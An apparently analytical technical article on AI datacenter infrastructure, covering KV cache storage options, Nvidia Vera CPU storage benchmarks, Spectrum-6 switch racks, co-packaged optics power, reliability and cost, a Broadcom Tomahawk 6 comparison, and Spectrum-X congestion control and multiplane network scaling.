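Vendors' own tests differ in how much benefit they report. NetApp's *KV cache offloading with vLLM LMCache and StorageGRID* summarizes a test in which two copies of vLLM shared a NetApp file system. It reports "virtually no downside" to the shared storage and a significant gain in "certain scenarios". That is a modest claim for a company that sells storage, and it is consistent with the academic results. SNIA's *Scaling Inference KV Cache Storage* (2026), a talk that cites Dell's tests, concludes that only complete runs with GPUs and the full software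 show how much storage helps.

### The Vera storage benchmarks

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia published measurements of how the Vera CPU performs on the operations that storage software runs on data. All are best-case results that compare Vera with an unnamed x86 processor, the type found in most servers.

| Operation | Vera's speed relative to x86 |
|---|---|
| AES-128 encryption | 1.43 times |
| AES-128 decryption | 1.29 times |
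| Reed-Solomon recovery (rebuilding lost data) | 3.26 times |
| CRC32C (detecting errors) | 3.67 times |
| Compression | 3.29 times |
| Decompression | 1.72 times |
| Compression, then encryption | 3.21 times |

Each test ran in a single process on data already in memory, with no drives or network. The tests therefore measured the performance of a processor, not a storage system, and didn't involve inference. Nvidia acknowledges that "end-to-end testing is still required" to find the effect on storage systems or GPUs.

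These results apply only loosely to KV cache, even as measures of the processor. A conversation's cache is written to flash once and may be read many times, so reading matters most for speed. Of the operations needed for a read, decryption and decompression show the smallest gains in the table. Reed-Solomon recovery applies to data stored with redundant copies or fragments, which CMX mostly doesn't keep. The CPU's speed at encryption and error checks also matters less if dedicated circuits do that work, as in the original BlueField-4 design.

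The results are more relevant to permanent storage. They could also support part of the fourfold energy claim if Vera used less power than an x86 processor for this work. Nvidia says it does in "selected workloads" but gives no figures in the article.

### What else an operator could buy

Flash behind a BlueField-4 is one of several ways to keep more context. The table compares four of them, along with recomputation, for one four-GPU Rubin server running the example model. All speeds are peak values from specifications or calculations.

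| Option | Capacity for one server | Reading speed | Open to other servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 3 TB | up to 1,800 GB/s per CPU | only by copying through the server |
| Four local flash drives (15.36 TB) | 61 TB | 114 GB/s | only by copying through the server |
| CMX | 64 TB | 100 GB/s, or 43 when all servers load | yes |
| Ordinary flash array (DDN) | as much as the buyer wants | 190 GB/s per box, shared | yes |
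| Recomputation | none needed | equivalent to 4 GB/s | yes |

Loading a cache from **main memory** used to be slow because it had to cross a PCIe link to the GPU. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives the example of a 65,000-token document whose 33-gigabyte cache takes 500 milliseconds to transfer, while processing a 32-token question takes 13 milliseconds. The faster link between the Vera CPU and the Rubin GPU cuts the transfer to a few tens of milliseconds.

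Capacity is then the limit. The 288 GPU servers in a POD have 864 terabytes of main memory in total. By Zhu and colleagues' ratios, when active caches fill the HBM, keeping paused caches for five minutes takes about 630 terabytes, and keeping them for an hour takes about 1,700. The servers' main memory could therefore cover five-minute pauses if operators used it for nothing else, but not hour-long ones.

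*EfficientAgent* (2026) argues that main memory helps only if it can hold the reusable context of all the active agents until each one's next call. If it is even slightly too small, agents that take turns can push out one another's caches shortly before those caches would be reused.

**Pooled memory** would let several servers share one large stock of memory over a connection standard called CXL. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance* supports the idea with tests in which loading saved data from main memory was faster than recomputing it in every setup, while loading from disk helped only with some models and machines. But those tests used ordinary main memory, so they don't establish how fast a shared pool would be. Memory also costs much more per terabyte than flash, which is why Wu and colleagues rejected it for large services.

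The startup Majestic Labs goes further and wants to replace GPUs and HBM altogether. Mellor (2026), in *Majestic Labs wants to solve memory-bound GPU problem*, reports that its planned server would have up to 128 terabytes of memory, shared by 12 processors the company designed. Four of these servers in a rack would hold 512 terabytes, as much as the HBM of 25 NVL72 racks. These are the company's claims, and a buyer would have to give up Nvidia's GPUs and software to test them.

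**Local flash** is the strongest rival to CMX. Four of the newest drives in each GPU server would match CMX in capacity and slightly exceed it in speed, without using the network, although the server would need room and cooling for them. CMX lets servers share the cache, but the value of sharing varies. Chen and colleagues found that only 0.4% of cache hits in SWE-bench coding sessions came from another session, and nearly all of those hits were on standing instructions and tool definitions. For their eight-billion-parameter reference model, about 18 gigabytes of cache would supply 90% of those hits, which is small enough to copy to every server. In Alibaba's coding traffic, however, 53% of repeated reads crossed sessions.

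Document search depends most on sharing between sessions, since all its cache hits in Chen and colleagues' data came from other sessions, but its maximum gain is 3.4 times. Agents with long private histories can gain far more, and local drives would often be enough for them if the router sends each session back to the same server. CMX is more useful to them when that server is busy or has failed.

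**GPU-initiated storage** lets the GPU request data from the drives itself, without going through the CPU. Nvidia calls its version SCADA. The manufacturer Wiwynn has shown a SCADA server with 2.9 petabytes of flash, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's high-speed AI data center storage servers break cover*. There are no published KV cache results for SCADA.

Tests of a related technique, GPUDirect Storage, are discouraging. It moves data straight from the drive to the GPU, although the CPU still makes the request. Kanichai and colleagues' prototype using it was slower than all their other versions. Wu and colleagues avoid the technique because its traffic competes with messages between GPUs. Direct requests should help most with many small reads, but the example model's cache consists of large blocks. Kanichai and colleagues found that a method that could start 26 times as many storage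 operations per second brought no measurable improvement in their tests. Compressed caches, with blocks of a few kilobytes, might benefit more.

**Ordinary flash arrays** are, or should be, the "traditional storage" in Nvidia's comparison. DDN's newest array has 24 drives in two rack units and reads up to 190 gigabytes per second, according to company figures in *DDN launches faster array HW and KV Cache SW for AI* (Mellor, 2026). An STX server of the same size, with the same number of drives, could send 400 gigabytes per second, about twice as much, if it has four network adapters. A fivefold difference from bandwidth alone would require slower arrays or much slower software. DDN's array also works with Nvidia's Dynamo, so buyers could compare the two systems using the same model and the same requests.

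**Recomputation** needs no extra equipment and suits short prompts and text that nobody will use again. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) finds that whether it is cheaper than storing and transferring the cache depends on the model, the hardware and how often the text returns. *MatKV* (2025) proposes a "ten-day rule" as a guide to when flash is cheaper than recomputing. Drives in a busy STX rack would overwrite most caches within hours or at most a few days. For text that returns within that time, the price of flash capacity is unlikely to be the deciding factor. It matters more whether the cache arrives sooner than the GPU could rebuild it, and whether main memory or a local drive could have supplied it just as well.

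## Inside the Spectrum-6 SPX networking rack

The SPX rack carries traffic between the other racks and holds little besides switches and the equipment to power and cool them. Nvidia doesn't give the number of switches in its account of the POD. CoreWeave, a cloud provider and Nvidia customer, describes a 48-unit rack of its own in *Liquid-Cooled Switching Doubles AI Network Bandwidth Per Rack*. That rack holds 16 SN6600-LD switches, each two units high.

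Together these 16 switches can carry 1.64 petabits per second. The 1,152 GPUs in a POD can send a combined 1.84 petabits per second, and much of that data crosses more than one switch, so a POD needs several of these racks for a full-speed network.

The switches have no fans or power supplies. They take 48-volt direct current from a metal bar at the back of the rack, and coolant carries away the heat. According to Nvidia's hardware manual, one SN6600-LD typically draws 3.3 kilowatts, so CoreWeave's 16 would draw about 53 kilowatts. Each switch needs 5.7 litres of coolant per minute, supplied at up to 45°C.

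CoreWeave calculates that, in a network for 16,000 Rubin GPUs, the new liquid-cooled switches use 30% less power and 62.5% less floor space than its older air-cooled ones. It credits liquid cooling, but the older switches also have a slower chip. A fairer comparison is with the air-cooled switch that Nvidia sells with the new chip. That switch draws 3.94 kilowatts with the same optics, and the liquid-cooled version draws 16% less. Some of that difference is unrelated to cooling, because the air-cooled switch converts alternating current itself, while the rack does this for the liquid-cooled one.

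Each switch has a small x86 management processor that runs Nvidia's Cumulus Linux or, on some models, the open-source system SONiC. Technicians can log in through separate one-gigabit ports when the main network is down. CoreWeave adds two devices of its own, which it also uses on its NVL72 racks. A valve assembly called Valvey controls coolant flow and detects leaks, and a controller called Racky collects power and cooling readings. CoreWeave can therefore manage GPU racks and network racks with the same software.

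### The chip and its ports

The Spectrum-6 chip has 512 lanes, each carrying 200 gigabits per second in both directions, for a total of 102.4 terabits per second (512 × 200 gigabits). *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes a central switching die surrounded by eight smaller input/output (I/O) dies, which works out to 64 lanes per I/O die.

Four lanes make an 800-gigabit port. A switch with plug-in optics has 64 sockets of eight lanes each, so it has 128 of these ports. CoreWeave counts the same sockets as 64 ports of 1.6 terabits, which is what each socket carries, but Nvidia's *Accelerated Ethernet Switching for AI and the Cloud* gives 800 gigabits as the maximum speed of a single port. Rubin servers don't need faster ports, because each GPU gets its 1.6 terabits per second from two 800-gigabit adapters. Operators can also split the lanes into 256 ports of 400 gigabits or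 512 of 200.

Nvidia builds four switches on this chip. The names ending in LD are the liquid-cooled models.

| Model | Chips | Optics | Ports | Cooling | Height | Typical power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN6600-LD | 1 | plug-in | 128 × 800 Gb/s | liquid | 2 units | 3.3 kW |
| SN6600 | 1 | plug-in | 128 × 800 Gb/s | air | 3 units | 3.94 kW |
| SN6810-LD | 1 | co-packaged | 128 × 800 Gb/s | liquid | 2 units | 1.96 kW |
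| SN6800-LD | 4 | co-packaged | 2,048 × 200 Gb/s | liquid | 5 units | 8.3 kW |

The SN6800-LD has a total capacity of 409.6 terabits per second, but its four chips work as separate switches. The chips have 2,048 lanes in total, and all of them lead out of the box, so none are left to connect the chips to one another. Data that enters through one chip can therefore only leave through the same chip. Inside the box, Nvidia rearranges ("shuffles") the optical fibres across the four chips. Presumably each of the 512 connectors on the front has one lane to every chip, which would explain why the manual lists only ports of 200 gigabits per second or less, while the product page also lists 512 ports of 800 gigabits per second.

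The box works as four parallel switches with the cabling already done. A server has to spread its traffic over all four, which Nvidia's adapters can do. Without the internal shuffle, technicians would have to split the fibres outside the box with patch panels or branching cables.

The larger model also saves space. Six of them would fit in the 32 units that CoreWeave's 16 switches occupy and would carry 2.46 petabits per second instead of 1.64, while using slightly less power. But each weighs 95 kilograms, compared with 33 for an SN6600-LD.

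When several packets need the same port at once, they wait in a buffer in the chip's memory. Nvidia gives the buffer's size as 160 megabytes in one part of its manual and 256 megabytes in another. At full speed, it would hold 12.5 or 20 microseconds of traffic, so senders have to slow down almost immediately when a port becomes congested.

### Ethernet or InfiniBand

The InfiniBand version of the rack uses Quantum-X800 switches. The co-packaged model, the Q3450, is four rack units high and has 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second, totaling 115.2 terabits per second. According to Optics & Photonics News' *NVIDIA Looks to Co-Packaged Optics for AI Factories*, each chip package has 18 optical engines, which convert between electrical signals and light. The switch has 72 engines in all, so it contains four packages, each handling 28.8 terabits per second.

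The best technical reason to choose InfiniBand is SHARP, which lets the switches do arithmetic on the data passing through them. In training, thousands of GPUs each calculate corrections to the same model and then need the sum of them all. In a common method without SHARP, the GPUs pass partial sums around a ring, and each sends almost twice as much data as it started with. With SHARP, each GPU sends its numbers once, and the switches add them up and send back the total. Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* gives the Q3450 switch's arithmetic speed as 14.4 teraflops (trillion operations per second). A Rubin GPU is far faster, at 35,000 teraflops (though at lower precision), but SHARP's gain comes from sending less data.

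This helps most with large training runs and scientific computing, where such sums are frequent. Inference across many servers often involves other kinds of messages. Operators have a second reason to keep using InfiniBand if they already have InfiniBand clusters and staff who know how to run them.

A buyer who picks InfiniBand for traffic between GPUs still has to run Ethernet in the POD, because Nvidia builds the STX and CPU racks around Spectrum-X Ethernet. CoreWeave's design for Vera Rubin supports both, according to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave Completes Industry-First Bring-Up And Validation Of NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. The SPX racks CoreWeave has described use Ethernet.

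### From electrical signal to light

Links between racks are too long for copper, so they use light. In most switches today, a plug-in transceiver converts between electrical signals and light. It is a module about the size of a finger that slides into a socket at the front of the switch.

The signal leaves the switch chip as a voltage and first crosses 15 to 30 centimetres of circuit board or cable to reach the socket. The voltage changes so fast that the signal loses most of its power on the way. Nvidia puts the loss at 22 decibels, which means about 0.6% of the power arrives. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* suggests that at 200 gigabits per lane, some designs would have needed as many as two extra chips per port to refresh the signal before it reached the front panel.

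Inside the transceiver, a digital signal processor (DSP) restores the shape and timing of the signal. A modulator then imprints the signal on laser light, which enters the fibre. At the other end, a detector turns the light back into a voltage, and a second DSP cleans up the signal. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) attributes roughly half of a typical module's power to the DSP.

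Co-packaged optics move the modulators and detectors into the same package as the switch chip. This shortens the electrical path to millimetres and cuts the loss to about 4 decibels, so 40% of the power arrives. That is 63 times as much as before, which is the basis for Nvidia's claim of "63x better signal integrity". A signal this strong doesn't need a DSP. In the single-chip Spectrum-6 switch, 32 optical engines with 16 lanes each surround the chip, and fibres connect them to the front of the switch.

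The lasers are outside the package, in removable modules at the front of the switch. Lasers are usually the first part of an optical link to fail, and a technician can replace these modules without opening the switch. Each module supplies steady light through a fibre, and the engines in the package encode data onto it.

One laser can also serve several lanes. In its slides for the 2025 Hot Chips conference, Nvidia counted eight lasers for every 1.6 terabits per second of plug-in optics and two for co-packaged optics. That bandwidth takes eight lanes, so plug-in optics need one laser per lane and co-packaged optics need one for every four. The SN6800-LD has 64 laser modules for its 2,048 lanes, so each module supplies 32 lanes and presumably contains eight lasers.

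### Watts per port

Nvidia's photonics page compares 25 watts per port for plug-in transceivers with 5 watts for co-packaged optics. If a port were 800 gigabits per second, the transceivers in the 128 ports of an SN6600-LD would use 3.2 of the switch's 3.3 kilowatts, leaving almost nothing for the chip. A port speed of 1.6 terabits per second fits much better. Co-packaged optics would then save 64 × 20 = 1,280 watts across 64 ports, close to the 1,340-watt difference between the manual's figures for the SN6600-LD and the SN6810-LD.

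The table converts the published figures to 800 gigabits per second. Notes by Sun list two earlier Nvidia figures, 30 and 9 watts per 1.6 terabits.

| Figures from | Plug-in | Co-packaged | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, current | 12.5 W | 2.5 W | 80% |
| Nvidia, earlier | 15 W | 4.5 W | 70% |
| Patel and colleagues, estimate for the Q3450 | 16–17 W | 4–5 W | 73% |
| Meta, for an older Broadcom switch | 15 W | 5.4 W | about 65% |

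The percentage power saving is smaller for the whole switch than for the optics alone, because the chip needs the same power with either type of optics. According to the manual, an SN6810-LD uses 41% less power than an SN6600-LD. The only figures from an operator show the smallest saving, but they are for a switch one generation older.

Suppose an operator connects 16,384 Rubin GPUs at 1.6 terabits per second each, using two layers of switches and enough capacity for all of them to send at once. The lower layer needs twice the GPUs' combined bandwidth, half of it facing down and half facing up, and the upper layer needs as much as the GPUs send:

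*lower layer: 2 × 16,384 × 1.6 ÷ 102.4 = 512 switches*

*upper layer: 16,384 × 1.6 ÷ 102.4 = 256 switches*

These 768 switches draw 2.53 megawatts with plug-in optics and 1.51 megawatts with co-packaged optics, a saving of 1.03 megawatts (figures are rounded). The GPU servers use the same transceivers in both cases.

A megawatt would power about 450 more Rubin GPUs at their maximum of 2.3 kilowatts, not counting their CPUs or cooling, but that is still under 3% of what the 16,384 GPUs draw at that setting. Patel and colleagues reach a similar result for Nvidia's previous generation, estimating that co-packaged optics save 23% of network power in a three-layer network but only 2% of the cluster's total power. If the change also lets the operator remove a layer of switches, the saving rises to 4% of the total.

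Some of this power saving is possible without co-packaged optics. Nvidia's manual also lists the SN6600-LD with simpler pluggable transceivers that restore only the outgoing signal. With these, the switch draws 2.79 kilowatts, which achieves 38% of the saving while keeping the optics easy to unplug.

### How often the links fail

A single link that drops out briefly (a "flap") can stall thousands of GPUs in a large training run. Nvidia's claims for co-packaged optics vary. In 2025 it promised ten times the resilience. It now advertises five times the uptime on one page, 15 times the reliability on another, and ten times the mean time between incidents in its announcement of Spectrum-6 deliveries. These may be different measures, but buyers can't reconcile them without the underlying failure counts. Using a quarter as many lasers would explain at most a fourfold improvement, and only if lasers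 caused every failure, so the higher figures must also depend on removing DSPs, sockets and connectors or on better lasers.

The best evidence so far comes from Meta, which tested 15 of Broadcom's 51.2-terabit co-packaged switches in a laboratory. In October 2025, Converge Digest's *Broadcom Validates 1M Flap-Free CPO Port Hours in Meta Testing* reported the first million port-hours without a flap. One port-hour is a 400-gigabit port running for an hour.

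A million hours is a modest amount of testing, since 15 such switches, with 128 of these ports each, accumulate that many port-hours in about three weeks. Patel and colleagues cite a mean time between failures of 550,000 hours for comparable plug-in transceivers at Meta. At that rate, those transceivers would average about two failures in a million hours, with roughly a 15% chance of none, so they could have passed the same test.

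Meta's later results are much stronger. Its switches ran for 4 million port-hours before the first failure, and the chance of plug-in transceivers lasting that long is less than 1 in 1,000. After 15 million port-hours, Meta put the mean time between failures at 2.6 million, nearly five times the figure for plug-in transceivers. That implies only about six failures, so the true ratio could be well above or below five. According to Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026), Meta had collected more than 50 million port-hours on a second generation of test systems by March 2026, and early results still favored co-packaged optics.

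The 768 switches in the example have the equivalent of 196,608 ports of 400 gigabits. At Meta's rates, a port would fail about every three hours with plug-in optics and every 13 hours with co-packaged ones. This assumes that Nvidia's optics last as long as Broadcom's, and there is no comparable public data to test that assumption. Nvidia uses a different type of modulator and faster lanes, and a data center has more dust and wider temperature swings than Meta's laboratory.

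Suppliers have published their own tests. Converge Digest's *Micas Hits 4 Million Link Flap-Free Hours in Testing* covers customer trials of a switch with the same Broadcom parts. In *Reliability Becomes the New Currency*, Lumentum, which makes Nvidia's laser chips, reports more than 100 million hours without a failure. Those tests covered only the lasers and were accelerated, meaning they used extra stress to simulate longer use.

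### Repairs, suppliers and lasers

Replacing a laser module in a co-packaged switch is nearly as simple as pulling out a failed plug-in transceiver and inserting another. The technician removes the old module with a special tool, cleans the new module and the socket, and slides the new one in. A running switch must not be without the module for more than 30 minutes. Only Nvidia's engineers may replace the modules in pre-production switches.

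There is no such procedure for an optical engine. If one fails in an SN6810-LD, the operator can do without the four 800-gigabit ports it serves, about 3% of the switch, or replace the whole unit. The switch weighs 32.5 kilograms, so replacing it takes two people or a lift. The operator also has to drain some of the coolant or attach a hose that gives it room to expand, and the switch must reach Nvidia within 45 days. Operators will probably keep spare switches and tolerate a few dead ports.

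Some failures could disable far more than four ports. Patel and colleagues cite a rate of 0.06% for failures that technicians can't repair in place, each of which could disable all 64 of the 800-gigabit ports on the switches Meta tested. Large operators are therefore still undecided, despite better reliability per port. Drew Alduino of Meta said in March that the industry had largely shown it could build these systems and now had to decide whether it should. Meta is exploring designs that technicians can repair on site.

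Buyers also worry about price. They can make suppliers of standard transceivers compete on price, but co-packaged optics come with the switch. For a Q3450, Patel and colleagues estimate that the engines and lasers cost $35,000 to $40,000 to make, about half the $72,000 a buyer would pay for generic transceivers. If Nvidia adds a 60% gross margin, the buyer pays $80,000 to $90,000 and loses the saving. The total cost of a three-layer network still falls by 31% in their model, which suggests that they compared it with a network using more expensive transceivers. The cost of the whole cluster falls by only 3%.

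Parts supply is another concern, because Nvidia has named only one company for each stage of manufacturing, with Lumentum making the laser chips. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* treats the working supply chain as a sign of maturity, since this technology has long been hard to make in volume. It also helps that the switches in the example network would need about 98,000 lasers instead of 393,000. But these lasers have to be more powerful than ordinary ones, so laser makers can't simply divert existing production, and a shortage at Lumentum would hold up every co-packaged switch.

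An alternative to co-packaged optics is to keep the plug-in module but remove its DSP, so that the switch chip drives the optics directly. Andy Bechtolsheim, co-founder of the switch maker Arista, prefers these linear pluggable optics. APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) explains that they use 30% to 50% less power than ordinary transceivers and that he considers them about as efficient as co-packaged optics for the current generation. However, the long electrical path remains, with no DSP to compensate for it, which is a serious problem at 200 gigabits per lane. Patel and colleagues calculate that linear optics cut transceiver power by 36%, while co-packaging cuts it by 84% but increases switch power, offsetting part of the saving.

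For now, buyers can avoid the decision because Nvidia sells the same chip with either kind of optics. Chu and colleagues expect the plug-in version to be more common, and CoreWeave's 16-switch rack uses it. Patel and colleagues see the co-packaged switches largely as practice for the more important task of connecting GPUs in different racks as one large processor, where copper cables are too short and transceivers would use too much power.

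### Broadcom's switch chip of the same capacity

Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 and Cisco's Silicon One G300 also carry 102.4 terabits per second. Broadcom was first, and began shipping the Tomahawk 6 in June 2025. Converge Digest's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6, the First 102.4 Tbps Data Center Switch* reports that the chip went from first samples to production in under three quarters. Broadcom (2025) announced the co-packaged version, Davisson, on 8 October.

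| | Nvidia Spectrum-6 | Broadcom Tomahawk 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes | 512 × 200 Gb/s | 512 × 200 Gb/s or 1,024 × 100 Gb/s |
| Fastest port | 800 Gb/s | 1.6 Tb/s |
| Co-packaged version | full production in August 2026 | shipping in October 2025 |
| Optical engines | 32 × 3.2 Tb/s | 16 × 6.4 Tb/s |
| Claimed power saving | 80% per port | about 70% |
| Replaceable lasers | yes | yes |

The ten-month gap between the two co-packaged versions somewhat overstates Broadcom's lead, because it is measured from Broadcom's first shipment to Nvidia's full production, which is a later milestone. Broadcom had also gained experience with the previous generation, which Meta tested.

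IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026) lists up to 64 ports of 1.6 terabits per second for the Tomahawk 6. These ports benefit adapters that can use them, but Nvidia's current adapters can't. The Tomahawk 6's option of 1,024 slower lanes is more useful to operators with older equipment. Spectrum-6 can also run its lanes at 100 gigabits per second, but it has only 512 lanes, so half its capacity would go unused.

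Power is harder to compare because ServeTheHome's *Broadcom Tomahawk 6* gives Broadcom's saving as about 70% without a figure in watts. That saving is very unlikely to apply to the whole switch, since the power use of Nvidia's switch falls by only 41% even though Nvidia claims a larger saving on the optics. Broadcom sells the chip to companies that build their own switches around it, so total power use also depends on their cooling and power supplies. Because Broadcom's optical engines are larger, a single engine failure disables eight 800-gigabit ports, twice as many as in Nvidia's switch.

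## How Spectrum-X Ethernet carries the traffic

The Spectrum-6 chip's rated capacity is no higher than that of rival chips from Broadcom and Cisco. Nvidia argues that the wider Spectrum-X platform lets a cluster use more of that capacity.

### What an AI cluster sends

In training, GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging results through collective operations, or collectives, which involve every GPU in a group. One of these, all-reduce, is the summing of corrections that SHARP speeds up on InfiniBand. No GPU in the group can continue until the last transfer arrives, so one slow link delays them all. At 800 gigabits per second, a 10-megabyte transfer takes 100 microseconds, so a delay of just 20 microseconds adds 20 percent.

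Mixture-of-experts models add less regular traffic. Their layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. When the experts are on different GPUs, each of these layers needs two all-to-all exchanges, one to deliver the tokens and one to return the results. Some experts get more tokens than others, so the links to their GPUs can fill up while other links have spare capacity.

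Inference also moves KV cache. If separate servers handle prefill and decode, the cache has to cross the network between them. Sending the 31-gigabyte cache of a median coding context takes about 40 milliseconds at the full 6.4 terabits per second of a server's east-west adapters. Reads from context storage arrive through the DPU, which is slower, and a single flash enclosure can easily use all of its bandwidth.

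Incast occurs when a receiver gets more data than it can handle, usually from many senders at once. Better routing can't fix it because all the routes end in the same link, so the senders have to slow down.

### Why large flows collide

A large network has many equally short paths between two servers. Ordinary Ethernet switches choose among them using equal-cost multi-path routing (ECMP). The switch computes a number, called a hash, from the addresses in a packet's header and uses it to select a link. All packets of one connection have the same addresses, so they take the same path and arrive in order. With thousands of small connections, the links end up about equally full.

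AI traffic has few connections, and each can fill a link. Suppose 32 GPUs send at full speed through a switch with 32 links to the next layer. If the hash assigns each flow to a link at random, the chance that every flow gets its own link is less than one in a trillion. On average, 36% of the links carry nothing, so total throughput is at most 64% of their combined capacity. The busiest link usually carries three or four flows, so the slowest transfer runs at a third or a quarter of full speed, and a collective operation has to wait for it to finish.

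Operators can make these collisions less severe by splitting each transfer over several connections, which gives the hash more flows to spread across the available paths. Some collisions still occur.

### How Spectrum-X avoids and controls congestion

Spectrum-X prevents most packet loss with priority flow control (PFC). Each switch monitors its buffers, and when one fills past a threshold, the switch signals the upstream device to pause. Ordinary Ethernet drops packets when a buffer is full. This is a problem for RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), the usual way to run RDMA on Ethernet, because in its standard form the sender must resend the lost packet and everything after it.

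The pause also stops packets bound for idle destinations. If it lasts, buffers further back fill up too, and the pauses can spread through the network in a "PFC storm". *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's own account of the design, reports no storms in more than two years of production. A watchdog program still runs to detect and stop any that occur.

OpenAI and Microsoft made the opposite choice and turned PFC off. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper by those two companies with AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia, shows why. When seven senders overloaded one receiver using ordinary RoCE and PFC, an unrelated transfer to an idle neighbour lost about 25% of its speed. But the test used a standard congestion control scheme called DCQCN, not Nvidia's, which is meant to slow the senders before pauses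 spread.

Spectrum-X switches use **adaptive routing**, choosing a link for each packet instead of hashing. The switch samples the queue length at each suitable port more than a million times a second, sorts the queues into a few levels, and sends the packet to one of the least full ports. The switch needs recent queue lengths to choose well. In a simulation by Khashab and colleagues, queues stayed short when the information was 100 nanoseconds old, grew almost fivefold when it was one microsecond old, and at 2.5 microseconds were as long as if the switch had chosen at random.

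In these networks, a packet can take any link up towards the top layer, but only one path leads from there down to its destination. A switch can therefore balance its own uplinks perfectly and still send too many packets for the same destination to the same upper switch. *Ofan* (McClure, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in a three-layer network with every server sending at full speed. Adaptive routing of Nvidia's type used less than 95% of the capacity. The paper's own method, which sends the packets for each destination over all the paths in turn, reached about 99%. One of the authors works at Nvidia, and another has a joint post there.

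A switch's own queues also don't show a broken link elsewhere in the network. Control software has to calculate how much capacity remains towards each destination and send the switches new weights, which takes much longer than choosing a port. With the new weights in place, disabling 10% of the links between switches on a 60-server cluster reduced bandwidth by only 11% and raised the slowest 1% of latencies by only 7%.

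Packets that take different paths arrive out of order, and a standard RoCE adapter treats a gap in the sequence as a lost packet. Nvidia's SuperNIC writes each packet's data straight to its final place in memory as it arrives, so it doesn't need a large buffer for early packets. It then reports finished transfers to the application in the right order.

This works for over 97% of traffic in Nvidia's production clusters. The rest is control messages that must arrive in order, so the network keeps them on fixed paths. Telling a late packet from a lost one is harder, which is Nvidia's main reason for keeping the network lossless. As a result, a failed link, which does lose packets, causes more disruption than congestion does.

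To control congestion, the sending adapter measures how long small probe packets take to reach the receiver and return. Switches also mark packets when a queue keeps growing even though adaptive routing has spread the load. The adapter uses the round-trip times and the marks to calculate how fast it may send to each destination. The probes also reveal when a receiver is slow because its GPU or internal connections can't keep up.

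A short burst can end before the signals return, leaving only the buffers and PFC to protect the network. Nvidia hasn't published the exact rules for raising and lowering the rate, so outsiders can't check how the system behaves under heavy incast, and other companies can't build a matching adapter from the paper.

If Spectrum-X spreads the packets of all jobs evenly and slows the senders that cause an overload, one job's burst shouldn't delay another's traffic, so the network doesn't need to reserve links for each customer. In one test, 16 servers ran an all-to-all exchange while 48 others ran a second one. The smaller job lost about 80% of its bandwidth on ordinary Ethernet and almost none on Spectrum-X.

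The network cannot isolate two jobs from each other when they use the same destination. If both read from one storage enclosure, they share its link, and congestion control can only divide that link's bandwidth between them.

### From 2,048 GPUs to 131,072

In a full-speed network with two layers, each lower switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for links to the upper layer. With *k* ports per switch, each lower switch connects *k*/2 GPUs. Each upper switch has one link to every lower switch, so there can be at most *k* lower switches:

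*GPUs = k × k/2 = k²/2*

The Spectrum-6 chip can provide 64 ports of 1.6 terabits per second, the full network speed of one Rubin GPU. Two layers of switches can therefore connect 64²/2 = 2,048 GPUs at full speed. A buyer with more GPUs would normally add a third layer.

A multiplane network instead splits each GPU's connection into eight links of 200 gigabits per second, each leading to a separate network, called a plane, with its own switches. At that speed, the same chip provides 512 ports, so each plane can reach 512²/2 = 131,072 GPUs. Dividing the connection by eight multiplies the network size by 8² = 64, which explains the "64x" on Nvidia's product page.

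ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Multiplane Network Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives larger numbers, 8,000 and 512,000 GPUs. These are based on four rails, with each of the four GPUs in a server joining a different network. The second number is still 64 times the first, but data that has to change rails must first move between GPUs over NVLink.

A single POD's size doesn't require planes, since its 1,152 GPUs are under the 2,048 limit. Each of its four rails has only 288 GPUs, so one 512-port switch per plane could connect a whole rail without a second layer. With four rails and eight planes, the POD would need 32 switches, or two racks like CoreWeave's, as long as its GPUs never had to reach another POD.

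A two-layer network also needs fewer switches. For each unit of GPU bandwidth, it needs three units of switch capacity, as in the earlier example with 16,384 GPUs, while a three-layer network needs five. This ratio of 5 to 3 is Nvidia's "1.7x fewer switches". Araujo and colleagues get the same result and add that two layers need two thirds of the optics that three layers do. A packet crosses at most three switches in a two-layer network, compared with five in a three-layer one.

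These savings don't depend on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI and Microsoft use the same layout with 51.2-terabit switches, some of which use Broadcom chips. These switches could also connect 131,072 GPUs with eight planes of 100 gigabits per second, but each GPU would get half the bandwidth. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) found almost identical all-to-all performance on multiplane and multi-rail networks, so splitting the connection doesn't seem to slow this traffic.

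The full network has 512 lower and 256 upper switches in each plane, or 6,144 in all. They would fill 384 racks at CoreWeave's density and draw about 20 megawatts at the SN6600-LD's typical 3.3 kilowatts each.

### What planes cost, and what happens when one fails

Each GPU now has eight links to eight switches, so the largest network has over a million links to GPUs and as many again between switches. Running a separate cable for each link would be impractical, so Nvidia uses shuffle boxes, unpowered devices that take the fibres from many adapters and regroup them by plane. A mistake in connecting one affects several planes at once.

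The planes aren't connected to each other inside the network, so the server has to divide the traffic among them. Nvidia does this in the adapter. Doing it in the library that runs the collectives would require software changes and move data in large pieces. For each destination, the adapter keeps a separate sending rate for each plane. It rules out any plane that is congested or broken, then sends the packet on the remaining plane with the shortest queue. The planes still appear to applications as a single network device.

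Separate rates matter when the planes have unequal capacity. If one of eight planes loses a fifth of its capacity and the adapter keeps sending equal amounts to each, all eight slow to 80%. If the adapter sends less to the damaged plane, the total is (7 + 0.8) ÷ 8 = 97.5% of full capacity. That is about 1.2 times as much, which matches Nvidia's claim.

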